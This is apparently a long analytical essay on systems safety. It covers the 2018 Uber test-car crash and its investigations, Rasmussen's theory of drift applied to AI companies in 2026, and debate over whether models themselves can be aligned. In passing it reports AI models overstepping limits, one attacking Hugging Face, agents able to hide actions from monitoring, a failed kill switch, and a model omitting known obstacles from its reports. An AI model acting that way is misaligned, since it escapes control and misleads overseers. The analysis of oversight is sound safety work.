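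Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the car did not warn the operator. When the second ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether.

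Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation, which assumes the brakes respond instantly, suggests that braking at once within the design's limits would have reduced the impact speed to 30 to 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the rate at which the software was allowed to increase braking. With that change, the same calculation gives an impact speed of 20 to 25 mph.

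A slightly earlier response might have prevented the collision. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to clear the car, which takes about half a second at an ordinary pace.

### The constraints missing around the car

The Volvo came with its own system for warning the driver and braking for pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. With both systems on, the brakes would have had two controllers, as the crews over Überlingen did. Uber avoided this conflict by disabling Volvo's system while its own was driving, but didn't replace all of the Volvo system's functions.

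Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's system active, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and wrote a priority rule for the brakes so that Uber's and Volvo's systems could run together.

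Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver and replaced the laptop with a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that Cruise, a competitor, used two people. A second person might have seen Herzberg, or noticed that the driver wasn't watching the road. The recording job also gave the driver a reason to look away.

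Uber had a camera facing the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The 18 cases were also evidence that the job did not keep people's attention, a problem that retraining or dismissing individuals would not fix.

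The group had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no *safety management system*, an organised way to assess risks and check that precautions work. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in that field. Macrae adds that staff could not halt testing if they saw a danger, and that new software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests.

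When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state required only that somebody, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. Developers did not have to apply for permission or explain how they would keep operators alert. According to Macrae, Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked the company's licences for flouting its rules. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

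### A person as the backup

While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She glanced down 23 times in the three minutes before the impact. She looked down six seconds before it and looked up about one second before it. Tests at the site showed that she could have seen Herzberg throughout, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

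The NTSB attributes the operator's inattention to *automation complacency*, people's tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it seldom fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Researchers have found automation complacency in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. As the machine improves, people become worse at noticing its remaining failures.

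"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had described the underlying problem. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, including watching for rare failures. But even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a source on which almost nothing happens. Operators also lose manual skills they don't use, although they will need them most when the machine fails in some unusual way. Bainbridge's argument implies that a human backup needs either regular work or a device that checks whether they are still attentive.

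This explains why Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching, but it does not fully explain what this operator did. She put her phone in place before setting off, and the show played for the whole trip. She broke a rule she had been taught rather than gradually losing concentration. The distinction matters more for judging her than for designing the test, because Uber needed a way to detect either kind of inattention.

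### Probable cause and the prosecutions

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate ways to address their automation complacency, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture"
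- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, thinks the NTSB correctly described how repeated uneventful trips destroy a driver's vigilance. He finds it inexplicable that the NTSB then treated the driver as the cause and Uber as a mere contributor. He also objects that the term "automation complacency" places the fault in the person's mind. Under Leveson's approach, the ranking of causes would matter less than whether investigators had explained why each controller failed to enforce its constraints.

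The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle administrators and one to Uber. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said Uber had been complacent too, because it had removed the second person from its test cars when the tests seemed to be going well. But the NTSB's sentence on probable cause mentioned only the operator and her phone.

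The operator was also the only party to face criminal charges. Tempe police had concluded that the collision was avoidable, according to Visual Expert's *Death By Uber Part 2*. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

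A criminal case decides whether a particular person or company committed an offence, so the outcome does not show that the operator had the most control over the risk. Uber decided how many people sat in the car, whether anyone watched the camera footage and when the car would brake. The case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although the operator's own conduct gave prosecutors much stronger grounds than a confusing cockpit would have.

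### The same crash under different accident models

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, applied eight accident analysis methods, including fault trees and CAST, to the crash. They wanted to recommend one for a possible British agency that would investigate road collisions. They rated each method on how many levels of the system it covered, how well it matched current theories of accidents, how sound it was, and how practical it was.

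Only CAST and AcciMap covered every level from equipment to government policy. AcciMap arranges decisions and events in layers, from government at the top to the road at the bottom, and links those that influenced one another. The researchers preferred AcciMap overall. It matched six of seven principles about how accidents happen, missing only a system's gradual shift from safe to unsafe. No method matched all seven.

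The researchers acknowledge that the principles came from Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who also created AcciMap, so the test favoured his method. They also rated the methods' practicality from their own experience. However, they did not choose EAST-BL, which Stanton had helped to create. They warn that AcciMap has no built-in list of causes to look for, so two analysts may produce different diagrams of the same crash.

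Stanton's *Actor Map and AcciMap* uses AcciMap and a map of the organisations involved to recommend changes to the wider system. Macrae coded 48 documents on the crash, including official records, Uber's own papers and detailed news reports, without using a ready-made diagram. He grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural.

| Analysis | What it adds | Limitation |
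|---|---|---|
| NTSB | The timeline, the operator's gaze, and tests of what could have prevented the collision | Puts the operator first among the causes |
| Stanton and colleagues | A comparison of how far up the system each method reaches | Ratings depend partly on the researchers' own judgement |
| Macrae | Staff unable to stop tests, no fixed track tests for new software, the choice of a lightly regulated state | Some evidence comes from journalists' interviews |

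Macrae's additions may come more from his wider range of documents than from his categories. An investigator using CAST would also have asked what Uber's managers knew and whether staff could stop a test, if someone had told the investigator about these issues. Stanton and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of which questions each method encourages than of which method finds the most causes.

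### Would a better model have saved her?

Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the collision. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would have handled an unfamiliar hazard.

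The simulation supports the component view, since changing the software was enough to prevent this collision. But engineers had changed more than the software's ability to recognise pedestrians. The new version also allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and followed different rules for braking. If the older software had kept that history, it might have predicted Herzberg's path even while alternating between "vehicle" and "bicycle". Some of the improvement therefore came from correcting requirements, and a pedestrian-recognition score would not have measured that part.

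Better controls around the same software would probably have saved her too. The Volvo's own braking, an attentive operator, or a camera that sounded a warning when the operator looked away might have prevented the crash. At 25 mph, the limit Uber later set, the car could have stopped in about 16 metres even under the original braking limits, and the software recognised the emergency 22 metres away.

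This second answer undermines the claim that the software's failure made the death unavoidable, but it does not excuse that failure. The Volvo's system would have helped because it could also detect pedestrians. Human supervision was the weakest of the alternatives, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Uber could reasonably test software that still made mistakes, but only if the rest of the system prevented those mistakes from killing anyone.

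### Oversight since the crash

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them in Pittsburgh that December, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's automatic braking on and installed a camera that alerted a supervisor when the driver looked away. It sold its automated-vehicle division to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which drew on the crash, asks for either a second operator or extra training for tests above 25 mph. Although the permit process was voluntary, all six developers testing in the state applied, and the state asked each one for more information before approving its application. Arizona had not changed its testing rules by the time the NTSB reported in 2019.

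In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems, which gave the agency feedback it had lacked in 2018. NHTSA eased some of these requirements in 2025. Crash reports help a regulator find a hazard after it has caused harm, but the NTSB had wanted somebody to examine each developer's precautions before testing began.

In October 2023, another car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi with no operator. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing safety concerns about the cars and misleading information from the company.

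Once Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is fully in force, the person in the driver's seat will not be liable for driving offences committed while an authorised car is driving itself, and a company will be responsible for how the car drives. Uber's test car would not have qualified, because authorisation requires a car to drive safely without anyone monitoring it.

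## Drift towards unsafe operation

Uber took the second operator out of its test cars when the tests seemed to be going well. One such saving can look sensible, but a series of them can leave a system far less safe than its designers intended. Safety researchers call this gradual change *drift*. The most influential account of it comes from Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer who created the AcciMap method.

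### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) observes that rules never specify every detail of a job. People choose among the remaining ways of doing it and adapt as conditions change. He notes that civil servants can strike just by following every rule to the letter.

Rasmussen's diagram shows the possible ways of working as an area enclosed by three boundaries. The organisation fails financially past one boundary, and staff have more work than they will accept past another. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident may follow. Working practices vary within the area as people try things out, which he compares to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers push practices away from financial failure, and staff push them away from heavy work, so overall they move towards the third boundary. Safety campaigns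 push the other way. Another line, just inside the third boundary, marks where people believe the limit lies, and the space between this line and the boundary is the margin for error.

The shop whose manager approves every refund above $200 has all three boundaries. If it checks too many refunds, it spends more than it can afford or gives the manager more work than she will accept. If it checks too few, costly mistakes get through. On a busy day she skims the requests and nothing goes wrong, so she skims them again the next day. A few months later the shop raises the limit to $300 to save her time, without anyone having decided to take on more risk.

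Rasmussen thinks defence in depth makes this movement hard to see, because losing one protection has no immediate effect while the others still work. Suppose a company has three independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of dangerous faults, and 50 such faults arise each year. One fault in 1,000 gets past all three, so the company has a 95 per cent chance of a year without an accident. If one check lapses, one fault in 100 gets through, but the company still has a 60 per cent chance of an accident-free year, after which it will probably conclude that it never needed the third check.

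Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. His chart of the causes includes extra equipment, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, time pressure and a changed docking procedure. People in different parts of the business had made these choices at different times, each trying to be efficient, and none of them could see how the choices combined. Rasmussen concludes that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary variation in people's behaviour would probably have caused an accident later.

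He doubts that wider margins help for long, because people tend to adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He prefers to identify the limit, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise near it. He adds that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

### Challenger, and two other accounts of drift

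The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its seven astronauts differently. Rubber seals in the booster rockets kept hot gas from escaping. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. Because those shuttles had returned safely, the engineers came to treat damage of that size as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, a few engineers repeatedly warned that launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for made failure more likely, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. In Vaughan's account, the managers' idea of what was normal had changed, so they were not knowingly gambling.

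Sidney Dekker uses the phrase *drift into failure* for an organisation's gradual move towards unsafe operation over a long period, and Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces the idea to Rasmussen's model. One of Dekker's cases is the Alaska Airlines jet that crashed off California in 2000 after a poorly greased screw in its tail wore out. Over the years the airline had extended the time between greasings in steps, from a few hundred flight hours to more than 2,000. The regulator accepted the changes, and no step caused visible trouble.

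Leveson agrees that systems tend to move towards higher risk, but she pays more attention to parts of a control structure that change at different speeds. On Ariane 5, for example, engineers changed the rocket's trajectory but kept the old guidance software. Rasmussen had noticed a similar mismatch in society, where technology changes faster than management, and management faster than law. He reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules.

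These accounts differ in what has to happen before safety declines. Rasmussen's requires pressure to save money or effort. Vaughan's requires repeated warning signs that turn out to be harmless, so that people revise their standard. Dekker's requires a long run of small steps, each of which looks reasonable compared with the one before. Leveson's requires only that somebody changes one part of the system and leaves another unchanged, which can happen in an organisation that is well funded and not under time pressure.

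The two mechanisms therefore need different remedies. A company worried about Vaughan's mechanism should have someone compare current practice with the original standard, not with last year's practice. A company worried about Leveson's should review its safety assumptions whenever it changes anything, even for the better.

### What has moved at the AI companies

AI companies work under strong commercial pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $2 trillion that day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a company can lose its lead after a short delay.

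The pace of releases is the easiest thing to document. David Robinson, OpenAI's safety transparency lead, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models in three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months. At that rate, OpenAI would launch 20 to 34 more in the six to ten years that Rasmussen's regulators needed to write their rules.

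A company can release models at a fast pace without giving testers less time, if it tests several versions at once or has software do work that people used to do. Release dates are public, but they do not show how many days testers had with the final version of a model, or which tests they had to skip.

Robinson mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable. The argument for the practice is that some problems appear only in real use, and a company learns more from many small releases than from one large one. In Rasmussen's terms, the company finds the limit by crossing it, which is a reasonable way to learn when the damage is small and reversible. Robinson thinks the harm from more capable models may be large and irreversible.

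OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company also says it is working more with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training.

Before AI companies build much more capable systems, Robinson wants them to use safety expertise from other industries and develop new science that would show whether models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cites nuclear power and aviation, where several layers of protection keep one failure from causing a disaster. Rasmussen's warning about defence in depth applies to this advice, because a company that adds layers must check each one separately,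 or it will not notice when one stops working.

His essay is good evidence of how OpenAI's approach looked to someone who worked on it, but weaker evidence of drift, because he describes a lasting habit of mind rather than a decline. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, gave more direct evidence of drift when he resigned earlier, in May 2024. He complained about what had happened to the company's safety culture "over the past years", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Similar complaints from two senior people, more than two years apart, are hard to dismiss as one person's grievance. But both chose to leave, and colleagues who thought the culture was improving had less reason to write about it.

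Anthropic's safety commitments have also changed. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for such a condition is that if one company stops while close rivals continue, the dangerous models still get built, possibly by less careful people. The new version also added published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information than a promise alone.

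Anthropic made this decision deliberately and announced it, so it does not fit Vaughan's pattern, in which people do not notice that their standard has moved. It fits Rasmussen's better, because competition weakened a rule that had held development back. The risk reports may make up for some of the loss, but they do not oblige the company to stop.

AI companies have also given their models wider access. OpenAI's staff can let an internally deployed model use much more of the internet and of the company's messages, code and infrastructure than it could in training. OpenAI acknowledges that this raises the risk and says it then relies more on alignment, protections around the model and live monitoring, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. The company has an obvious reason to accept the risk, since a model needs access to the code to help much with it.

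Leveson's concern is whether the monitoring keeps up with this access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. Only a series of reviews could show whether monitoring had fallen behind or had never been complete.

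### Steps in the other direction

From August 2026 both companies also took steps that cost them time.

| Date | Company | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The need for stronger safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face |
| August | Anthropic | Paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests |
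| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not meet its safety standard |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced that it had moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment |

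OpenAI announced its August pause in the weeks after the attack, and Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had its own agents test the new defences and fixed the flaws they found.

The withheld release is the clearest case of a company stopping short of the limit. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for persistence, so OpenAI gave up a commercial advantage before the public could use the model.

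Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model may have met the same standard, or OpenAI may have lowered it. Outsiders could tell which only if they knew what the standard was. The new model tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Whether this counts as a small deviation that OpenAI has come to accept depends on how OpenAI judged the same fault in earlier models.

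Anthropic's delay is different because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei announced the company would move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post that is skeptical of the announcement, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because the company told investors in an October filing that it was delaying training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos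 on 9 November.

Other critics think the steps are too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He and Amodei disagree about how far away the limit is, which neither of them can measure.

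By late November the companies' staff were debating stronger measures. Employees at both companies said that some unreleased models had become harder to control and might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Neither company had announced a general halt.

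Most of these steps followed an incident, as Rasmussen's model predicts. An accident or near miss shows people where the limit is, and they move away from it. The model also predicts that the old pressures will then push them back towards the limit, but a few months is too short to tell whether this will happen.

### Drift, or only change?

One objection is that drift is easy to see once people know that an accident followed. Readers of the *Challenger* record know which of NASA's many warnings mattered, so they are subject to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured. Rasmussen also drew his examples from court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, so he looked only at organisations that had accidents.

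Accident reports can exaggerate the link between drift and accidents because they leave out plants that drifted without having one. Suppose 60 of an industry's 100 plants gradually relax a procedure, and five of the 100 later have an accident. If four of those five had relaxed the procedure, investigators will find drift in 80 per cent of accidents. But 56 of the 95 plants without an accident, or 59 per cent, had also relaxed it. Accidents are still more common among plants that relaxed the procedure, at 4 in 60 compared with 1 in 40 for the others. However, the difference is much smaller than the accident reports suggest, and with so few accidents it might be chance.

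A second objection is that critics can call any change of policy drift. They can describe a release as drift, a pause as a short interruption of drift, and a rewritten policy as drift in the documents. The idea explains nothing if no event could count against it. Some changes that look like drift are improvements. Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits far less often than Mythos 5 in staged tests, and a company might reasonably spend fewer days looking for a fault that had become much rarer. A change should count as drift only if it reduces a protection, nothing else makes up for the reduction, and the people responsible have not assessed the total effect of the changes so far.

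The most serious objection to applying the idea of drift to AI is that the limit of safe operation is unknown. Naval engineers can calculate how much water on its car deck will capsize a ferry, but nobody can calculate how much access, or how little testing, makes an AI agent dangerous. Robinson himself says that current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after release. Claims such as "the companies are close to the edge" are therefore impossible to check, though researchers can still measure whether practice is moving away from a fixed starting point.

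### Indicators that would test the claim

In the abstract of *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argues that competition makes such measurements more necessary, because companies that must constantly adapt need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. Accident counts arrive too late to serve as these indicators. The table lists proposed earlier signs for AI companies.

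| Indicator | What drift would look like | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days testers have with the final version of a model | Fewer days with each release | Faster or better tests |
| Share of agents' actions that a monitor or a person reviews | A falling share as permissions widen | Reviews that people no longer do carefully |
| Safety thresholds changed after a model failed them | A growing number, mostly loosened | Thresholds that were badly set at first |
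| Known faults that a company accepts at release | More of them, and older ones | Better tests that find more faults |
| Time from a serious alert to a complete stop, measured in drills | Longer times, or fewer drills | Drills that staff expect |

Small changes can add up quickly. Suppose testers have 30 days with a model and the company cuts that time by 10 per cent at every release. After 12 releases, testers have about eight and a half days. At Robinson's rate, that would take three and a half years. A reviewer who compared each release only with the one before would never see a cut of more than three days.

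OpenAI has published one such figure, saying that a new central control can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command, without relying on each project's own shutdown. Robinson had criticised an earlier incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. Repeated drills would show whether the control still works within 35 seconds after the company changes the systems around it.

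Writing down predictions in advance makes the claim of drift testable. The indicators should worsen as rivals release new models, improve after an incident, and worsen again over the following months. If they held steady through a year of close competition with no public incident, that would count against drift at that company. A single poor quarter would prove little either way.

Outsiders would have to collect at least some of the figures, since a company can improve a number without improving safety. Staff who know that managers are counting near misses may report fewer of them. Evaluators could check for this by planting faults and recording how many the staff find and report. Amodei has proposed a law that would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which would let them run such tests.

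*Unsafe at any AUC* adds that, besides collecting the figures, a company must agree in advance that a certain result will decide the matter. Otherwise people will argue about it afresh each time, as NASA and its contractor did the night before the *Challenger* launch. For example, a company could commit to delaying any release that leaves testers fewer than 20 days, and let an outside evaluator confirm the number of days.

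## Whether an individual model can be the unit that is aligned

Testers would still spend those 20 days on a single model. Some writers in the systems tradition doubt that extra days would help much, because they think no test of a model by itself can show that it is safe. If they are right, a laboratory that publishes an alignment rating for a model has rated the wrong thing.

Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

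1. Whether a model's behaviour does harm depends on the system around it.
2. A property that depends on the system does not belong to the part.
3. Developers want aligned models because they want safety.
4. Therefore the individual model is the wrong unit to align, or to call aligned.

### Versions of the argument

Dobbe made a version of this argument in his 2022 chapter and later applied it to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he objects that the experts defined safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs. He calls this reliability, a property a model can have on its own. More accurate facial recognition can make a system more dangerous if its owner wants to persecute people. Airlines, by contrast, fly safely with unreliable weather forecasts because crews get fresh measurements and train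 for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, since safety requirements come from a particular use.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar argument, mainly about misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024. Snover, an engineer who had just attended a STAMP workshop at MIT, makes the most sweeping version of the argument in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026). Snover claims that calling a component safe is the same sort of mistake as saying that a melody smells of pine.

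*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll, Andrew Smart, Stuart Geiger and Abigail Jacobs, makes a milder claim. It treats alignment, like benchmark scores, as something testers can measure in a component, and it considers such properties necessary for responsible design but insufficient for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that aligning models is useful. Only Dobbe and Snover approach the full conclusion, and even they object mainly to the word "safe".

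### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email, which may say only that a project is due and that the details are on a web page. The harm lies in the page, which the model never sees, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a model that never stated a falsehood could still help a propagandist, who could have it summarise true news stories and then add the misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased reluctance to vaccinate 50 times as much as false ones did.

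These cases strongly support the premise that harm depends on the system, but Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally also included intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented.

Their argument also depends on the model seeing little of the task. An agent that writes the email, builds the web page and sends out the messages sees most of the scheme, so it has much better grounds for refusing than a model asked for one paragraph. A fraudster can still divide the work among several accounts or models so that no single agent sees most of the scheme.

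Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies look at an account's whole history, which the company has but the model never does, instead of judging each request separately. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudster, and each request is 1.05 times as likely to come from a fraudster as from an honest customer. A single request is almost no evidence, but after 200 such requests the odds are about 17 to 1 that the account is fraudulent, provided each request is independent evidence.

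### Glasses and hard disks

Snover says it is meaningless to ask whether a hard disk is safe. A hospital that keeps its only copy of patients' records on one disk has an unsafe system, but another could use the same kind of disk safely by copying the records to three distant data centres and checking them every few hours.

But a glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, because "fragile" means that it would break if something struck it. Philosophers call such a property a *disposition*. Wrapping the glass in paper makes it less likely to break without changing the glass itself. Its fragility therefore belongs to the glass, even though whether it breaks depends on its surroundings. The premise that a system-dependent property cannot belong to the part does not distinguish a disposition, such as fragility, from an event, such as breaking.

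Snover's own advice relies on models having dispositions. He writes that engineers who build with AI should start by learning the component's flaws, which he calls the hardest step because models, unlike disks, come without a specification sheet. He wants researchers to supply failure rates and thresholds that designers can work with, which would be facts about the model.

Alignment could also be a disposition, describing what a model would do across many situations. That disposition would depend heavily on conditions. The research model that attacked Hugging Face, for example, behaved far better with the instructions and software of OpenAI's products. An accurate description of that model would list how often it behaves in particular ways under different conditions, as an engineer's table lists the strength of a steel at different temperatures. The steel does have a strength at each temperature,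 but "strong" is a poor summary if the bridge will stand in the Arctic, and "aligned" is a poor summary of a model for the same reason.

### One model behind two labels

Snover borrows another example from the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, in which an app labels a photograph "hot dog" or "not hot dog". He argues that if the software around the model passes on only those two answers, the model's cleverness does not matter. He then imagines the same model recommending diagnoses in a rural emergency room, with no doctor checking them.

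Suppose that, when they have the means, one model oversteps its limits on one task in 100,000 and another on one task in 1,000. Each model can run either the hot dog app or an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month with access to a company's email, customer records and payments.

| | Hot dog app | Agent with broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversteps on 1 task in 100,000** | None | About one harmful act a year |
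| **Oversteps on 1 task in 1,000** | None | About ten harmful acts a month |

Snover is right that moving from the app to the agent creates the danger, since both models are harmless in the app. But once the company has granted the permissions, the choice of model changes the number of harmful acts a hundredfold. The models already differed in the app, though the difference could not show there.

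The app is harmless because nobody relies on it for anything that matters, not because it has only two labels. If the same software sorted meals into "contains nuts" and "no nuts", the model would still have only two answers, but a wrong one could kill somebody.

### What an aligned model is trying to do

Safety is a property of the whole system, but it does not follow that alignment is too, even if developers want alignment only for the sake of safety. That would follow only if being aligned meant being safe. Bridge builders want strong steel because they want safe bridges, but strength is a property of the steel.

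One influential definition separates alignment from safety. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its owner wants some is still aligned in this sense. An intent-aligned model can therefore do harm through ignorance, and a badly misaligned one can do none if it only labels photographs. So showing that safety depends on the whole system does not show that intent alignment does.

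If developers adopt this reply and use "aligned" only for what a model tries to do, a model with an excellent alignment rating may still misjudge doses or prices, and a buyer who treats the rating as a measure of safety will be misled.

Intent alignment also depends partly on something outside the model, namely whose intent it is meant to follow. The shop's refund agent may be trying to do what the shop wants while the customer wants something else. The developer, the shop and the customer each give it instructions, so anyone rating the agent's alignment has to specify whose wishes count and in what order.

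Testers must also infer a model's goals from its behaviour, and that behaviour can mislead them, just as the warehouse robot's perfect record misled its developers.

### One flaw in thousands of services

Two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agreed with a number of their points but objected to ruling out interventions in either the model or the system in advance. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and at other times in the system or the way a company deploys it, and that choosing the right place takes skill.

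O'Keefe uses "model property" in a practical sense, to describe where a repair works best, so it does not refute the philosophical claim that safety belongs to systems. But for anyone deciding what to repair, the practical question is the one that matters, and its answer depends heavily on how many services share the model.

Suppose that 5,000 services each depend on a model with a 1 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw. If each service has its own model, about 50 services will have a flawed one, and the number will nearly always be between 30 and 70. If all 5,000 share one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of them has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all of them do. The average is 50 in both cases, but a shared model can fail in every service at once.

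This is a *common mode failure*, like the design error that disables both copies of a program. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) extends the concern to separate models trained on the same data, which will probably have similar limitations. The model is also the better place to repair a flaw, because the developer could correct it once. If the developer leaves the flaw to its customers and 95 per cent of them build adequate protections, 250 services remain exposed. The case for treating the model as a unit therefore comes partly from systems thinking, which has long paid special attention to components that many others depend on.

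### The model's place in a hazard analysis

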